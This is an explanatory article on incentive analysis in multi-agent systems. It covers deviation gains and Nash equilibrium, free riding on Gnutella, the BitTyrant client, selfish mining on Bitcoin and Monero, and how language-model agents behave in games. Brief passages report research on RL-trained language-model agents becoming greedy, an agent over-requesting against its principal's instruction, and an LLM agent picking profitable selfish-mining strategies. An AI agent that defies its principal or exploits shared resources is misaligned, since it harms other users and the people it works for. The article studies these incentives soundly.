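# Incentive analysis of multi-agent systems: checking that no agent gains by deviating

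## What a stable prescribed behaviour is

A multi-agent system is a collection of programs, robots or people that act in the same environment, so that what each of them gets depends partly on what the others do. The designer of such a system usually wants its members to behave in a certain way, such as drivers keeping to one side of the road or computers sending data more slowly when the network is full. Incentive analysis means checking whether a member could do better for itself by behaving differently, and changing the system if it could. It uses game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, which AI researchers have applied to artificial agents since the 1980s.

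The prescribed behaviour is the way the agents are intended to behave, and a deviation is any other behaviour open to an agent. A prescribed behaviour is stable when no agent gains by deviating while the others keep to it. Computing whether a behaviour is stable requires a few more definitions.

### Two agents and one queue

Two companies share a computing cluster. Each has a software agent that submits jobs to a common queue and requests capacity for them from the scheduler. The cluster's operator tells both agents to request only what their jobs need. If both comply, each gets a payoff of 3. If one agent inflates its requests while the other complies, the inflating agent gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both inflate, the scheduler holds machines idle for nonexistent work, and each agent gets 1.

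A payoff is a number for how well an outcome serves an agent, and it must reflect what drives the agent's choices. In the queue, it might be the number of useful jobs finished per hour. A strategy is a full plan of what to do in every situation the agent can meet. In this example, the agents choose once and simultaneously, so a strategy is "comply", "over-request", or a random mixture of the two.

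Write $s_i$ for the strategy of agent $i$, $s_{-i}$ for the strategies of everyone else, and $u_i(s_i, s_{-i})$ for the payoff that agent $i$ expects from the combination. A best response is a strategy that gives agent $i$ its highest payoff while $s_{-i}$ stays fixed. The deviation gain is the distance between what a best response would earn and what the agent earns now:

$$g_i(s) = \max_{s_i'} u_i(s_i', s_{-i}) - u_i(s_i, s_{-i})$$

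It can never fall below zero, because keeping the current strategy is always one of the choices in the maximum. When both agents comply, a best response for either is to over-request, and the deviation gain is 5 − 3 = 2. The other combinations work the same way:

| Agent A | Agent B | Payoffs (A, B) | Deviation gains (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| complies | complies | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| over-requests | complies | 5, 0 | 0, 1 |
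| complies | over-requests | 0, 5 | 1, 0 |
| over-requests | over-requests | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which every deviation gain is zero. Only the bottom row qualifies. Letting agents randomise adds no other equilibrium, because over-requesting gives a higher payoff against both a complier (5 rather than 3) and an over-requester (1 rather than 0). A strategy that does worse than another whatever the other agents do cannot be part of an equilibrium. The definition considers only one agent changing strategy at a time; stronger concepts also cover groups that deviate together.

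The proof that made equilibrium central to game theory uses the same subtraction. In *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) showed that every game with finitely many players and options has at least one equilibrium, provided that the players may randomise. For each option of each player, he subtracted the player's current payoff from the payoff of switching to that option, and replaced negative results with zero. His rule then shifts each player's probabilities towards the options with positive numbers. In the queue, starting from full compliance, over-requesting scores 2 and complying scores 0, so the rule cuts each agent's probability of complying from 1 to 1/(1 + 2), or one third. A second application cuts it to 3/13, about 23%, and further applications push it towards zero. The rule leaves a set of strategies unchanged only if all the numbers are zero, which is exactly the condition for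 equilibrium, and Brouwer's theorem from topology guarantees that at least one such set exists.

The proof does not show that the equilibrium is a good one. In the queue, the two agents get a total of 2 at equilibrium, but would get 6 if they both complied. An operator who wanted only stability could get it by prescribing over-requesting. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994) traces this game to the Princeton mathematician Albert Tucker, who made it up in spring 1950 for a seminar that a psychologist at Stanford had asked him to give. He wanted to show non-mathematicians what an equilibrium is and how it can be one that society would not want.

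### What an instruction changes

The operator's instruction does not affect the payoffs in the table. Even if the operator repeats it in firmer words or has both agents acknowledge it, an agent still gets 5 by deviating and 3 by complying. To make compliance stable, the operator has to change something that produces the gain from deviating.

One option is to change the payoffs. Suppose the operator can detect inflated requests and charges 3 for each. An agent that over-requests while the other complies then gets 2, less than the 3 it would get by complying. An agent facing an over-requester also does better to comply (0 rather than −2), so compliance is the best choice whatever the other agent does. A charge of 1.5 is too small to achieve this. Over-requesting is still better when the other agent complies (3.5 rather than 3), but worse when the other agent over-requests (−0.5 rather than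 0). If neither agent randomises, the stable outcomes are then those in which one agent over-requests and the other complies, whereas without a charge both would over-request.

The operator could also change the options available to agents, for instance by measuring each job and refusing any request above the measured need. The maximum in the formula then no longer includes over-requesting, so agents can't gain from it. But the maximum still covers everything else an agent can do, and a new rule can make possible some behaviour that nobody thought to list.

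Changing what the agents want can also make compliance stable. Suppose each agent values the other company's payoff at a fraction $w$ of its own. Mutual compliance is then worth 3 + 3$w$ to it, and over-requesting against a complier is worth 5 + 0. Compliance holds once $w$ reaches two thirds, which is a high weight to give a competitor's payoff. An instruction can work in the same way. A language model trained to follow instructions may request only what it needs because it was told to, in which case 5 is its owner's payoff from over-requesting, not its own. The weakness of this approach is that the operator of the queue writes neither agent, so it doesn't control what they want, and an agent that cares about the other company earns 0 for its own if the other agent does not share that concern.

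### Deviation without malice

Even well-meaning developers need to consider deviation. The deviation gain does not depend on intent, and a profitable deviation can arise in several ordinary ways in a system whose members mean no harm.

The owner may rewrite the agent. Real clusters have had this problem with human users. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011), a paper on dividing up cluster resources, describes a cluster with separate quotas for the "map" and "reduce" stages of data-processing jobs. Users who found the map slots scarce ran their map work in the reduce slots. At a search company, users could have dedicated machines if they kept them busy enough, so some added loops that did nothing except keep the processors running. These users wanted to get their jobs done, not to attack the system, and the loops were a response to a rule presumably meant to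 prevent waste.

Training can have the same effect without anyone deciding on it. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) took several open-source language models that started out fairly cooperative and trained them on three games by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it takes higher-reward actions more often. Each agent's reward was its own payoff. One game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the moves labelled A and B instead of "cooperate" and "defect", so that the models could not just recall the textbook answer. In all three games, the average reward fell to the level agents get when they all act greedily.

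Another of their games resembles the queue. Two agents divide hats, books and balls, which they value differently, by each naming how many they want. If they request more of an item than there is, it is shared in proportion to their requests. In a simplified version, there are ten hats, worth 10 each to agent A and 1 each to agent B, and ten books with the values reversed. If each agent asks only for the item it values most, each gets 100. If A asks for everything while B still asks only for books, A gets all the hats and half the books, worth 105, and B gets 50. If both ask for everything, each gets 55. A gains only 5 points by asking for everything when B does not, but the outcomes rank in the same order as in the queue, and training produced greedy agents. Piche and colleagues stress that this greed can arise without anyone intending it, when separate agents each optimise their own objective.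 The result concerns the standard training method, not language models as such, because the same researchers used a method that takes the other agent's interests into account during training and got cooperative agents that could resist exploitation.

Agents can also reach an equilibrium by copying, even if no single agent learns. Nash described a "mass action" interpretation of equilibrium in his doctoral thesis but left it out of his published papers. The economist Jörgen Weibull discussed it at length in the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues published. In this interpretation, players need not understand the game or do any complex reasoning. Large populations play it repeatedly, and the players gather experience of which options do better. If the frequencies of the options settle down, they settle at an equilibrium. Biologists independently arrived at a similar idea for animals and plants,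 which inherit their strategies and do not deliberate.

Weibull's main example of copying is the replicator dynamic, in which the share of a strategy grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average. If many companies' agents meet in random pairs at queues like the one above, and 99% of them comply, compliers average 2.97 and over-requesters 4.96. Companies looking for a better agent will copy the over-requesters, who stay ahead as compliance falls. When only 10% still comply, compliers average 0.3 and over-requesters 1.4. Although each company copies an agent that is doing better than its own, the population ends with everyone over-requesting and earning 1.

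In this model, agents that only imitate can never pick up a strategy that no agent is using. A population in which all agents comply will therefore keep complying until a single over-requester arrives, even though it is not at an equilibrium. So in testing, a long trouble-free run is weak evidence of stability if all the agents came from the same supplier, or if none had yet tried anything else.

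### How the question entered AI research

For much of the early history of distributed artificial intelligence, researchers saw no need for incentive analysis. They studied how several programs could split a problem, share partial results and avoid interfering with each other, and they assumed that the programs' goals did not conflict. That is often reasonable if one designer builds all the agents. *Deals Among Rational Agents* (Rosenschein and Genesereth, 1985) called this the "benevolent agent assumption" and argued that it would not hold in the real world. One example was an automated secretary that arranges a meeting with another person's automated secretary. Each secretary's owner has their own preferences, and neither secretary has any reason to give way just because the other asks.

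Rosenschein and Genesereth were continuing work they had begun with Matthew Ginsberg. *Cooperation Without Communication* (Genesereth, Ginsberg and Rosenschein, 1986), first circulated as a Stanford report in 1984, studied rational agents with differing goals that cannot talk to one another. The three wanted to prove that such agents never end up at an outcome that is worse for all of them than another available outcome, which would have ruled out mutual over-requesting in the queue. They could not, and Rosenschein and Genesereth attributed the failure to the lack of communication.

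In 1985, Rosenschein and Genesereth proposed resolving the dilemma by letting agents make deals. Each agent submits a list of the joint outcomes it would accept. If some outcome is on every list, it becomes the deal (a fair arbiter picks if there are several), and the agents must carry it out. In the queue, agent A would accept "A over-requests, B complies", but it knows that a rational B will not list that outcome. If A lists nothing else, there will be no deal, and both agents will over-request and get 1 each. A therefore loses nothing by adding "both comply" to its list. B reasons the same way, and "both comply" becomes the deal because it is the only outcome on both lists. Rosenschein and Genesereth conclude that there is no dilemma when agents can communicate.

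That is a little too strong, because it depends mostly on the word "must". If the agents could talk but not bind themselves, each could promise to comply, over-request anyway, and gain the same 2 as before. A binding deal removes the dilemma because the agents can't break it once it is made. The 1985 framework assumes an enforcer but doesn't specify who that would be.

In the early 1990s Rosenschein and Gilad Zlotkin moved the question to the design stage. They imagined engineers from rival electronics firms trying to agree on rules for how their hand-held assistants would negotiate with one another. No firm can dictate what another puts in its device, but the firms can choose the rules together. Rosenschein and Zlotkin compared candidate rules by properties that included stability, efficiency and simplicity. Rules are stable if no agent has a reason to depart from the strategy intended for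 it. These properties can conflict. For example, a rule that divides the work well may reward an agent for lying about the work it has.

A parallel line of research studied social laws, which are restrictions on what agents may do, like traffic rules for robots. The early work also assumed that agents obey. Tennenholtz (1998), in *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, dropped that assumption. In his definition, a law for two agents forbids some of each agent's options. The law is useful if each agent keeps at least one permitted option that guarantees it a chosen minimum payoff as long as the other obeys. A useful law is stable if no forbidden option guarantees an agent more than the permitted ones do, again assuming the other obeys, and if all of an agent's permitted options guarantee it the same amount.

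By this test, "never over-request" is not a stable law for the queue, because against an obedient partner the forbidden option guarantees 5 and the permitted one only 3. The only stable law is the perverse one that forbids complying. In other games, though, forbidding some options has an advantage over telling each agent exactly what to do. Tennenholtz gives the example of two investors with four options, A to D. If both stay with A and B, each does reasonably well. If the law fixes one investor's choice, the other can exploit it by moving to C or D. But C does badly against one of the two permitted choices and D does badly against the other, so a law that forbids only C and D deters each investor from deviating by leaving it unsure whether the other will choose A or B.

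A stable law does not always exist. Tennenholtz gives an example of a game with two options for each agent that has no stable law at any minimum payoff, whereas Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in every finite game. Finding a stable law is NP-complete in general, so no known method is fast on all large cases. The problem becomes tractable when one agent has far fewer options than the other.

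The more important limit is that Tennenholtz assumes agents compare options by the payoff each one guarantees, meaning its worst case. This suits a contractor who has promised a client a minimum delivery. The deviation gain compares expected payoffs, so a law can be stable by one measure and not by the other. Suppose that the investors' permitted options always pay 1, and that the forbidden option C pays 4 against A and 0 against B. A cautious investor avoids C because it could pay 0. If the other investor picks A and B equally often, C pays 2 on average, and an investor who compares averages will break the law for a deviation gain of 1.

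## Network protocols whose users gained by deviating

The two agents on the shared queue are invented, but their situation is common. Developers can prove that software for an open network works when every machine runs it, but they can't make anyone run it. Since about 2000, some users of file-sharing networks and cryptocurrencies have gained by deviating from the protocol.

### Free riding on Gnutella

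Gnutella was a file-sharing network without a central server. A user's program sent a search request to its neighbours, which passed it on, and any computer that held a matching file answered. The network depended on users sharing files as well as downloading them. A user could deviate without any programming, simply by sharing no files. Uploading used part of a user's connection, and users could download just as much if they shared nothing, so the deviation gain was all the connection capacity that sharing would have used.

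In *Free riding on Gnutella* (2000), Adar and Huberman sampled the network's messages over 24 hours. Almost 70% of users shared no files, and the top 1% of sharing hosts returned nearly half of all responses. Free riders were spread evenly across internet domains, and the users who shared files did not necessarily have the ones others wanted. Adar and Huberman expected performance to degrade and thought the system might collapse.

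*Free riding on Gnutella revisited* (2005) updated earlier data on Gnutella and found that the network's overall performance was getting worse. *The Impact of Free-Riding on Peer-to-Peer Networks* uses mathematical models to argue that such networks can operate effectively despite a lot of free riding. These findings can both be true because a download leaves the original file in place, so a few generous hosts can serve many people who share nothing.

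Adar and Huberman also suggested a fix: a market in which peers buy and sell computing resources. In August 2000, Declan noted on the Politech mailing list that a new system, MojoNation, was trying this. Researchers who later examined BitTorrent, a more successful attempt, described MojoNation's currency as cumbersome.

### A faster BitTorrent client

BitTorrent makes a user's downloads depend on their uploads. Users downloading the same file form a swarm, and each member, or peer, passes on the pieces it has while collecting the rest. The protocol prescribes a form of tit-for-tat. Every 10 seconds, a peer picks the others that have recently sent it data fastest and sends data to them, dividing its upload capacity equally. It also sends data to a couple of peers chosen at random, which lets newcomers get started and helps it find better partners. A peer that uploads nothing receives data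 only when others choose it at random.

Piatek, Isdal and colleagues (2007), in *Do incentives build robustness in BitTorrent?*, found a weakness in this scheme. To get data back from a peer, a sender has to upload to it faster than competing senders do, but going any faster than that earns nothing more. In their model, built from upload capacities measured on live swarms, a peer sending 100 KB/s to each partner could drop to 15 KB/s and lose only about 1% of its chance of getting data back. A further cut to 10 KB/s would lower that chance by roughly 40%. A peer therefore gains by finding the lowest rate that still works for each partner and using the capacity it saves to upload to additional partners.

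BitTyrant is a client that uses the unmodified BitTorrent protocol but chooses its uploads to get the most data back for its upload capacity. For each peer $p$, it estimates $u_p$, the upload rate needed to get data back, and $d_p$, the download rate that $p$ then provides. It ranks peers by $d_p/u_p$ and serves them from the top until its upload capacity runs out. A peer that returns 20 KB/s for 5 KB/s thus comes before one that returns 30 KB/s for 15 KB/s. To find $u_p$, BitTyrant offers 10% less after a peer has reciprocated for three rounds and 20% more after a peer fails to reciprocate.

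For the live test, Piatek and colleagues picked 114 popular swarms sharing files of up to 1 GB, most with 300 to 800 peers. They joined each swarm simultaneously with BitTyrant and with unmodified Azureus, the most popular client at the time, and capped both at 128 KB/s of upload. The median download was 1.72 times as fast with BitTyrant, and a quarter of the downloads finished at least twice as fast. In 12 swarms the difference was under 10%, possibly because the peers holding the complete file were too slow for strategy to matter. These figures are a lower bound on the deviation gain at that upload speed, because the gain is defined using the best possible client, and BitTyrant may not be the best.

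A second experiment tested what happens when everyone deviates, using 350 machines on PlanetLab, a shared research network. When all of them ran BitTyrant but still gave away their spare capacity, downloads became faster, because fast peers found good partners sooner. But when fast peers also capped their uploads at 100 KB/s, beyond which uploading more hardly helped them, the average download time rose from 314 to 733 seconds for slow peers and from 108 to 190 seconds for peers with 100 KB/s of capacity. Even then, as in the queue, each peer did better by deviating, in this case by running BitTyrant instead of a standard client.

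Piatek and colleagues released BitTyrant for free in January 2007, when, according to *BitTyrant makes a turbulent entry into digital filesharing* (2007), about 80 million people had BitTorrent software. They thought BitTorrent worked well "simply because most people use client software as-is", and they did not predict that these people would switch. In their 2006 measurements, three programs accounted for 82% of users, so a handful of developers were in effect choosing the strategy for most of the network. Nobody could therefore tell from the size of the gain when users would start to deviate, and one popular program's next update could bring the deviation to millions of them at once.

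*BitTorrent is an Auction* (2008) proposed a fix in which a peer divides its upload bandwidth in proportion to what each partner has sent, so sending more always earns more. The paper proves that, within its model, no peer gains by gaming this rule. In its experiments, the new client downloaded faster against both standard and BitTyrant clients. The paper also reports that a peer can deviate in a different way, by under-reporting the pieces it holds, which keeps its neighbours interested for longer.

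### Selfish mining, step by step

Bitcoin records its transactions in a public chain of blocks. Computers called miners compete to solve a puzzle, and the winner adds the next block and collects a reward. A miner's chance of winning is proportional to its share of the total computing power, and most miners join pools that divide the income. Under the protocol, miners should publish each block as soon as they find it and build on the longest chain they know, or on the one they heard of first if two are equally long. Miners receive rewards only for blocks that end up on the longest chain.

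*Majority is not Enough* (Eyal and Sirer, 2013) showed that a minority pool could earn a larger share of the rewards than its share of the computing power by withholding blocks. Until then, the common view was that it could not. The pool, with a share $\alpha < 1/2$ of the computing power, keeps the first block it finds secret and starts working on the next one, while everyone else follows the protocol.

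The others may find a block before the pool finds its second. The pool immediately publishes its hidden block, and the network has two chains of equal length. A race follows. The pool builds on its own block, and so does a fraction $\gamma$ of the other miners, those that heard of the pool's block first. Whoever finds the next block settles the race:

- The pool finds it (probability $\alpha$) and gets paid for two blocks.
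- Another miner finds it on top of the pool's block (probability $\gamma(1-\alpha)$), and each side gets one.
- Another miner finds it on top of the rival block (probability $(1-\gamma)(1-\alpha)$), and the others get two.

If the pool instead finds a second block before the others find one, it leads by two. It keeps mining in secret until the others have cut the lead to one, then publishes all its blocks. Its chain is longer, so all miners switch to it, and the blocks the others found in the meantime become worthless. The lead shrinks on average by $1-2\alpha$ per block found, so it takes $1/(1-2\alpha)$ blocks on average to fall from two to one. The pool finds a share $\alpha$ of these, in addition to its first two.

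Eyal and Sirer calculate how often the system is in each state. Counting blocks from one moment without a fork to the next gives the same answer more quickly:

| What happens | Probability | Pool's paid blocks | Others' paid blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others find the first block | $1-\alpha$ | 0 | 1 |
| Pool finds the first, others the second | $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ | $2\alpha+\gamma(1-\alpha)$ | $(2-\gamma)(1-\alpha)$ |
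| Pool finds the first two | $\alpha^2$ | $2+\alpha/(1-2\alpha)$ | 0 |

Write $P$ and $O$ for the two columns of blocks, each weighted by the probabilities and summed. An honest pool gets a share $\alpha$ of all paid blocks, so withholding pays when $P/(P+O) > \alpha$, or equivalently $(1-\alpha)P > \alpha O$. Dividing by $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ and cancelling equal terms leaves

$$\gamma(1-\alpha) + 2\alpha + \frac{\alpha^2}{1-2\alpha} > 1$$

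Multiplying by $1-2\alpha$ and collecting terms gives $\gamma(1-\alpha)(1-2\alpha) > (1-\alpha)(1-3\alpha)$. The factor $1-\alpha$ drops out, and what remains rearranges to

$$\alpha > \frac{1-\gamma}{3-2\gamma}$$

If no other miners build on the pool's block during a race ($\gamma = 0$), the pool needs more than a third of the computing power to gain by deviating. If half of them do ($\gamma = 1/2$), it needs more than a quarter, and if all of them do ($\gamma = 1$), any share is enough. With 40% of the power and $\gamma = 0$, the pool ends up with 48.4% of the paid blocks.

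Eyal and Sirer thought $\gamma$ could approach 1 in Bitcoin as it stood, because a pool could plant many listening nodes that spread its block faster than the rival's. They proposed that miners choose at random between equally long chains, which sets $\gamma$ to 1/2 and the threshold to a quarter. By the same formula, though, random choice would help a badly connected pool, whose $\gamma$ would otherwise be below 1/2.

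Later theoretical work has mostly found the protocol more vulnerable. In *Optimal Selfish Mining Strategies in Bitcoin*, Sapirshtein, Sompolinsky and Zohar (2015) computed near-optimal withholding strategies and found that even small miners sometimes gain by deviating when the model includes network delays. According to Ghasemi, Ameri and Meybodi (2026), the share of mining power needed to profit from deviating falls to single-digit percentages in models that give the attacker more options.

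### Selfish mining in practice

The best-documented selfish mining campaign targeted Monero, a smaller cryptocurrency designed for privacy. In August 2025 Qubic, another blockchain network, turned its miners to Monero and claimed a "51% takeover". Lee and Kim (2025), in *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, identified Qubic's blocks from network records and from keys that Qubic later disclosed. Qubic's share averaged 23.38%. It exceeded 50% during a few individual hours but never over a whole day.

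Lee and Kim found ten periods of sustained forking, in which Qubic's share averaged 28.33%. Its blocks tended to reach other miners after the competing ones, so $\gamma$ was close to zero and the threshold was close to a third. At a share of 28.33%, the formula predicts that selfish mining yields 24.6% of the paid blocks. Qubic got 25.75%, slightly more than predicted but less than it would have earned by mining honestly. Wasted blocks also slow the chain, which makes Monero lower the puzzle's difficulty, and Qubic benefited from that between its attacks. Even so, over the ten periods and the gaps after them, it earned 11,045 blocks, 4% fewer than the roughly 11,505 it would have earned by mining honestly.

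Some of the shortfall may have come from clumsy execution, since Qubic occasionally mined two blocks that competed with each other. Monero users also reconstructed some of Qubic's hidden blocks from its network traffic and tried to publish them early, until Qubic encrypted its messages and held back transaction data. Lee and Kim could not tell how much these efforts contributed to the shortfall. They suggest that Qubic may have wanted publicity and support for its own token more than mining income. If so, an analysis that counted only block rewards would have wrongly predicted that Qubic would not attack at its usual share.

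Selfish mining has also been suspected in Bitcoin, but the evidence is much weaker. In March 2026 Foundry, Bitcoin's largest pool, mined seven blocks in a row and displaced two blocks that the pools AntPool and ViaBTC had already published. *Two block reorg at height 941880* (b10c, 2026) collects the timings, and one participant in the discussion concluded that this was effectively selfish mining and probably intentional. A miner working for Foundry then shared the jobs it had received. They show that Foundry's miners worked on AntPool's block for about a second before switching to Foundry's own, and then did the same with ViaBTC's. If Foundry had been hiding a block, its miners would already have been building on it. Long runs are also unremarkable for a pool of this size. *Consecutive Block Patterns Don't Match What Hashrate Predicts* (2026) reports that Foundry had 1.19 times the expected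 number of runs of seven or more blocks, which is within plausible variation.

Public monitoring can miss a pool's unpublished blocks. *Introducing the Merge Mining Monitor* (2026) describes a tool that has used the records of other cryptocurrencies to recover more than 2,200 discarded Bitcoin blocks, many of which left no lasting trace on Bitcoin's own network. Twenty were Foundry's, lost within about 20 hours in September 2025, apparently through a technical fault that cost the pool some 47 bitcoin. However, a selfish pool profits by displacing blocks that others have already published, and those are harder to hide. In the model in *Bitcoin Blockchain Dynamics* (2015), selfish mining raises the number of discarded blocks from 0.5 to about 10.8 a day. A participant in b10c's discussion put the visible rate of discarded blocks in Bitcoin at around one per thousand blocks, or one a week. A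 large, sustained selfish mining campaign would stand out against that rate, though a short one might not.

A pool above the threshold might still mine honestly, because it can't be sure of its $\gamma$ before it tries and because the gain comes late. Foundry mined about 29% of Bitcoin's blocks in September 2025, enough to profit if $\gamma$ is 1/2 but not if it is 0. Bitcoin adjusts its difficulty only every 2,016 blocks, about two weeks, and until then the wasted blocks are lost income. The pool with 40% of the power and $\gamma = 0$ would at first earn about 15% less per day than by honest mining. Because the chain would grow more slowly, the first adjustment could take nearly three weeks. Lee and Kim point out that this delay makes on-and-off attacks less attractive in Bitcoin than in Monero.

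Miners may also want to protect the system that pays them. Eyal and Sirer allowed for this but guessed that such miners were few, and they warned of an imminent collapse once a pool passed the threshold. Thirteen years later, that collapse has not happened. Large operators also pass up safer gains. When two pools find blocks at nearly the same time, each can expect to earn more by building on its own, because if it finds the next block it is paid for both. Foundry does this but AntPool does not, and b10c, in *Mining Pool Behavior during Forks*, could not establish why. But lack of expertise is becoming less of an obstacle to deviating. Finkbeiner and Shaw (2026) found that a general-purpose language-model agent could reliably pick the most profitable mining strategy from network conditions at low cost, as could a simple decision tree.

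### Misreported random numbers

File sharing and mining offered obvious rewards from the start, but textbook algorithms usually assume that the computers running them have no stake in the result, or that only a limited fraction are faulty and the rest follow the algorithm. *Distributed MIS Algorithms for Rational Agents using Games* (Salevemula and Pai, 2025) examines one such algorithm when every computer has a preferred result.

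A maximal independent set is a set of nodes in a network such that no two are neighbours and every node outside the set has a neighbour in it. It could determine, for example, which of several interfering radio transmitters may broadcast. In a standard algorithm by Métivier and colleagues, each node draws a random number between 0 and 1 and sends it to its neighbours. A node with a lower number than all its neighbours joins the set, its neighbours drop out, and the remaining nodes repeat the process.

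Suppose that a node gets a payoff of $v$ for joining and 0 for staying out. In a network of two honest nodes, each joins with probability one half. If one node always reports 0 instead of its random draw, it is certain to join and gains $v/2$ by deviating. Its neighbour can't prove the deviation, because 0 is a possible draw. If both always report 0, neither is ever lower and the algorithm never ends. Luby's older algorithm has the same flaw, because nodes volunteer with a small probability and a node can volunteer every time and claim that it did so by chance. Removing the randomness doesn't solve the problem either, because if the lowest serial number wins, some nodes know from the start that they will never join and have no reason to take part.

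The fix is to make each random outcome depend on two nodes with opposed interests. In Salevemula and Pai's first algorithm, each node plays rock-paper-scissors with every undecided neighbour and joins only if it wins all its games. Against a neighbour that picks at random, every move wins with probability one third, so a node gains nothing by choosing its moves strategically. A node that sends no move loses that game. The algorithm is slow because a node with ten neighbours wins all its games only about once in 59,000 attempts. The proven bound on running time grows exponentially with the number of neighbours.

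The second algorithm avoids this by going back to random numbers. Each node picks a neighbour as its opponent, and both draw a random string of bits. The node's number has a 1 wherever the two strings differ and a 0 elsewhere. If either string is truly random, so is the result, whatever the other node does. The opponent signs its string so that the node can't swap it for a better one. The algorithm takes a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the network's size, but every node needs to know the others' public keys.

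A node could still ignore the outcome and declare itself selected. To deter this, Salevemula and Pai let its neighbours abort, which reduces the cheater's payoff to 0. They prove that, with this threat, no single node gains by deviating at any point, even after others have deviated. The proof relies on the neighbours getting 0 whether they abort or accept being left out. If they valued a finished result even slightly, they would do better to accept being left out, and the cheater would remain selected. The guarantee also covers only one deviator at a time. A node and its chosen opponent could agree on their strings in advance and produce the lowest possible number.

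## Describing the players, their options and their payoffs

The deviation gain is the maximum over the options the analyst has listed, computed from the payoffs the analyst has assigned. A mistake in either can produce a gain of zero for a system in which agents do gain by deviating. In the shared queue, a charge of 3 for each inflated request seemed to make compliance stable. But if the scheduler divides its 12 machines equally among the registered agents when the cluster is full, a company can gain without inflating a request. Two companies with one agent each get 6 machines. If one of them registers a second agent under another name, it gets 8 machines, leaves 4 for its competitor, and incurs no charge. The earlier calculation was correct for the options listed, but registering a second agent was not among them.

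### Who is choosing

Each request in the queue has three parties behind it: the agent that submits it, the company the agent works for (its principal), and the developer that trained the agent's model. Any of the three can cause a deviation. The agent may inflate a request on its own, the company may rewrite the agent's instructions, and the developer may release a new version of the model that changes how every customer's agent behaves at once.

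In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) distinguish failures of control from failures of cooperation, which can look the same from outside. If a company tells its agent to comply and the agent over-requests anyway, control has failed. If both agents do exactly what is best for their own companies and each ends up with 1, control is perfect but cooperation has failed. Making agents more obedient to their principals would fix only the first problem. They also distinguish alignment (whether the parties want similar things) from capability (how good they are at getting them). An agent that inflates its requests because it can't estimate the size of a job lacks capability, and charging it will not improve its estimates.

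A player may also be an adviser who does not take part in the game directly. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model that advises many people as a single player. In the paper's model, a large population of clients plays many copies of the same game at once, with opponents matched at random. Each client follows one provider's advice and does not know who advises its opponent. A provider's payoff is the total payoff of its clients.

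Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get −2 each, two defectors get −4 each, and a lone defector gets 0 while its partner gets −5. One provider advises 90% of the clients on each side of the game, and a second advises the other 10% and tells them to defect. The large provider's clients mostly meet each other, which changes what it should tell them:

| Large provider's instruction | Average against its own clients | Average against the others | Overall average |
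|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone cooperates | −2 | −5 | −2.3 |
| One side cooperates, the other defects | −2.5 | −4.5 | −2.7 |
| Everyone defects | −4 | −4 | −4 |

The large provider does best by advising its clients to cooperate, although any single client would gain by ignoring the advice. An analyst who treated the clients as the players would predict that everyone defects. The small provider does best by telling its clients to defect. They meet a cooperator nine times in ten and average −0.4, which is better than the large provider's clients do in this game. In other games that Shaki and colleagues work through, the largest or a middle-sized provider gets the best result.

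Suppose a provider advises a share $p$ of the companies on both sides of the queue, and all the other companies over-request. With the queue's payoffs, the provider's clients average 3$p$ if they all comply and 1 if they all over-request. If the provider tells one side to comply and the other to over-request, they average 0.5 + 2$p$. Full compliance is therefore the best advice once the provider has more than half the market.

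Shared advice matters only if a provider advises more than one side of the same interaction. Shaki and colleagues prove that if each provider advises a single side, such as only buyers or only sellers, the possible outcomes are exactly the equilibria of the ordinary game. The analyst therefore needs to know how often users of the same model meet each other, as well as how many participants use it.

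The game model assumes that clients obey and that providers care about the clients' total payoff. Shaki and colleagues present this as a possible future, noting that developers today mostly optimise answers for the individual user. An AI model optimised for each company separately would advise every company to over-request, and treating the companies as the players would then give the right answer. The researchers expect a change because developers train AI models on the approval of many users, which could amount to training on those users' total payoff.

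### Copies of one model

The deviation gain is calculated on the assumption that one agent changes its behaviour while the others keep theirs. That assumption is weaker when the agents are copies of one model, even if no provider plans for the whole population. If a new version of the model starts to over-request, both companies' agents do so at once, and each one's payoff falls from 3 to 1 instead of rising to 5.

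Philosophers have long disagreed about whether a copy should itself reason this way. Under causal decision theory, an agent should consider only the effects of its choice. Its choice does not cause the other copy's choice, so it should over-request. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should treat its choice as evidence of what the other copy will do, so it should comply.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) defines an equilibrium that covers the cases between independent agents and exact copies. Suppose both agents play strategy $s$, and each believes that if it switched to another strategy $s'$, the other would also switch to $s'$ with probability $b$ and otherwise keep to $s$. Then $s$ is a similarity equilibrium if neither agent expects to gain by switching to any $s'$. This is Nash equilibrium when $b$ is 0. When $b$ is 1, the agents are exact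 copies and choose whichever common strategy is best for both.

In the queue, an agent that switches from complying to over-requesting expects $b$ × 1 + (1 − $b$) × 5, or 5 − 4$b$, which is less than the 3 it gets from complying once $b$ exceeds one half. But the agent could also over-request only occasionally. With $b$ at 0.6, over-requesting one time in ten earns 3.014, slightly more than full compliance. To rule out all such mixtures, $b$ must be at least two thirds. In Kundu and colleagues' version of the dilemma, any $b$ above one half is enough.

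They then gave nine language models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and a similarity score between 0% and 100%, with ten samples for each decision. Without any mention of similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. When given a score, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at a score of 80%, where it did so 70% of the time, and never cooperated at 100%. An analyst therefore can't assume that copies of a model will or won't cooperate without testing that model.

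The models were also bad at distinguishing meaningful scores from meaningless ones. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores that supposedly came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly disregarded these scores, but still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%. An agent that cooperates because of a meaningless score is easy to exploit, since anyone can claim to resemble it.

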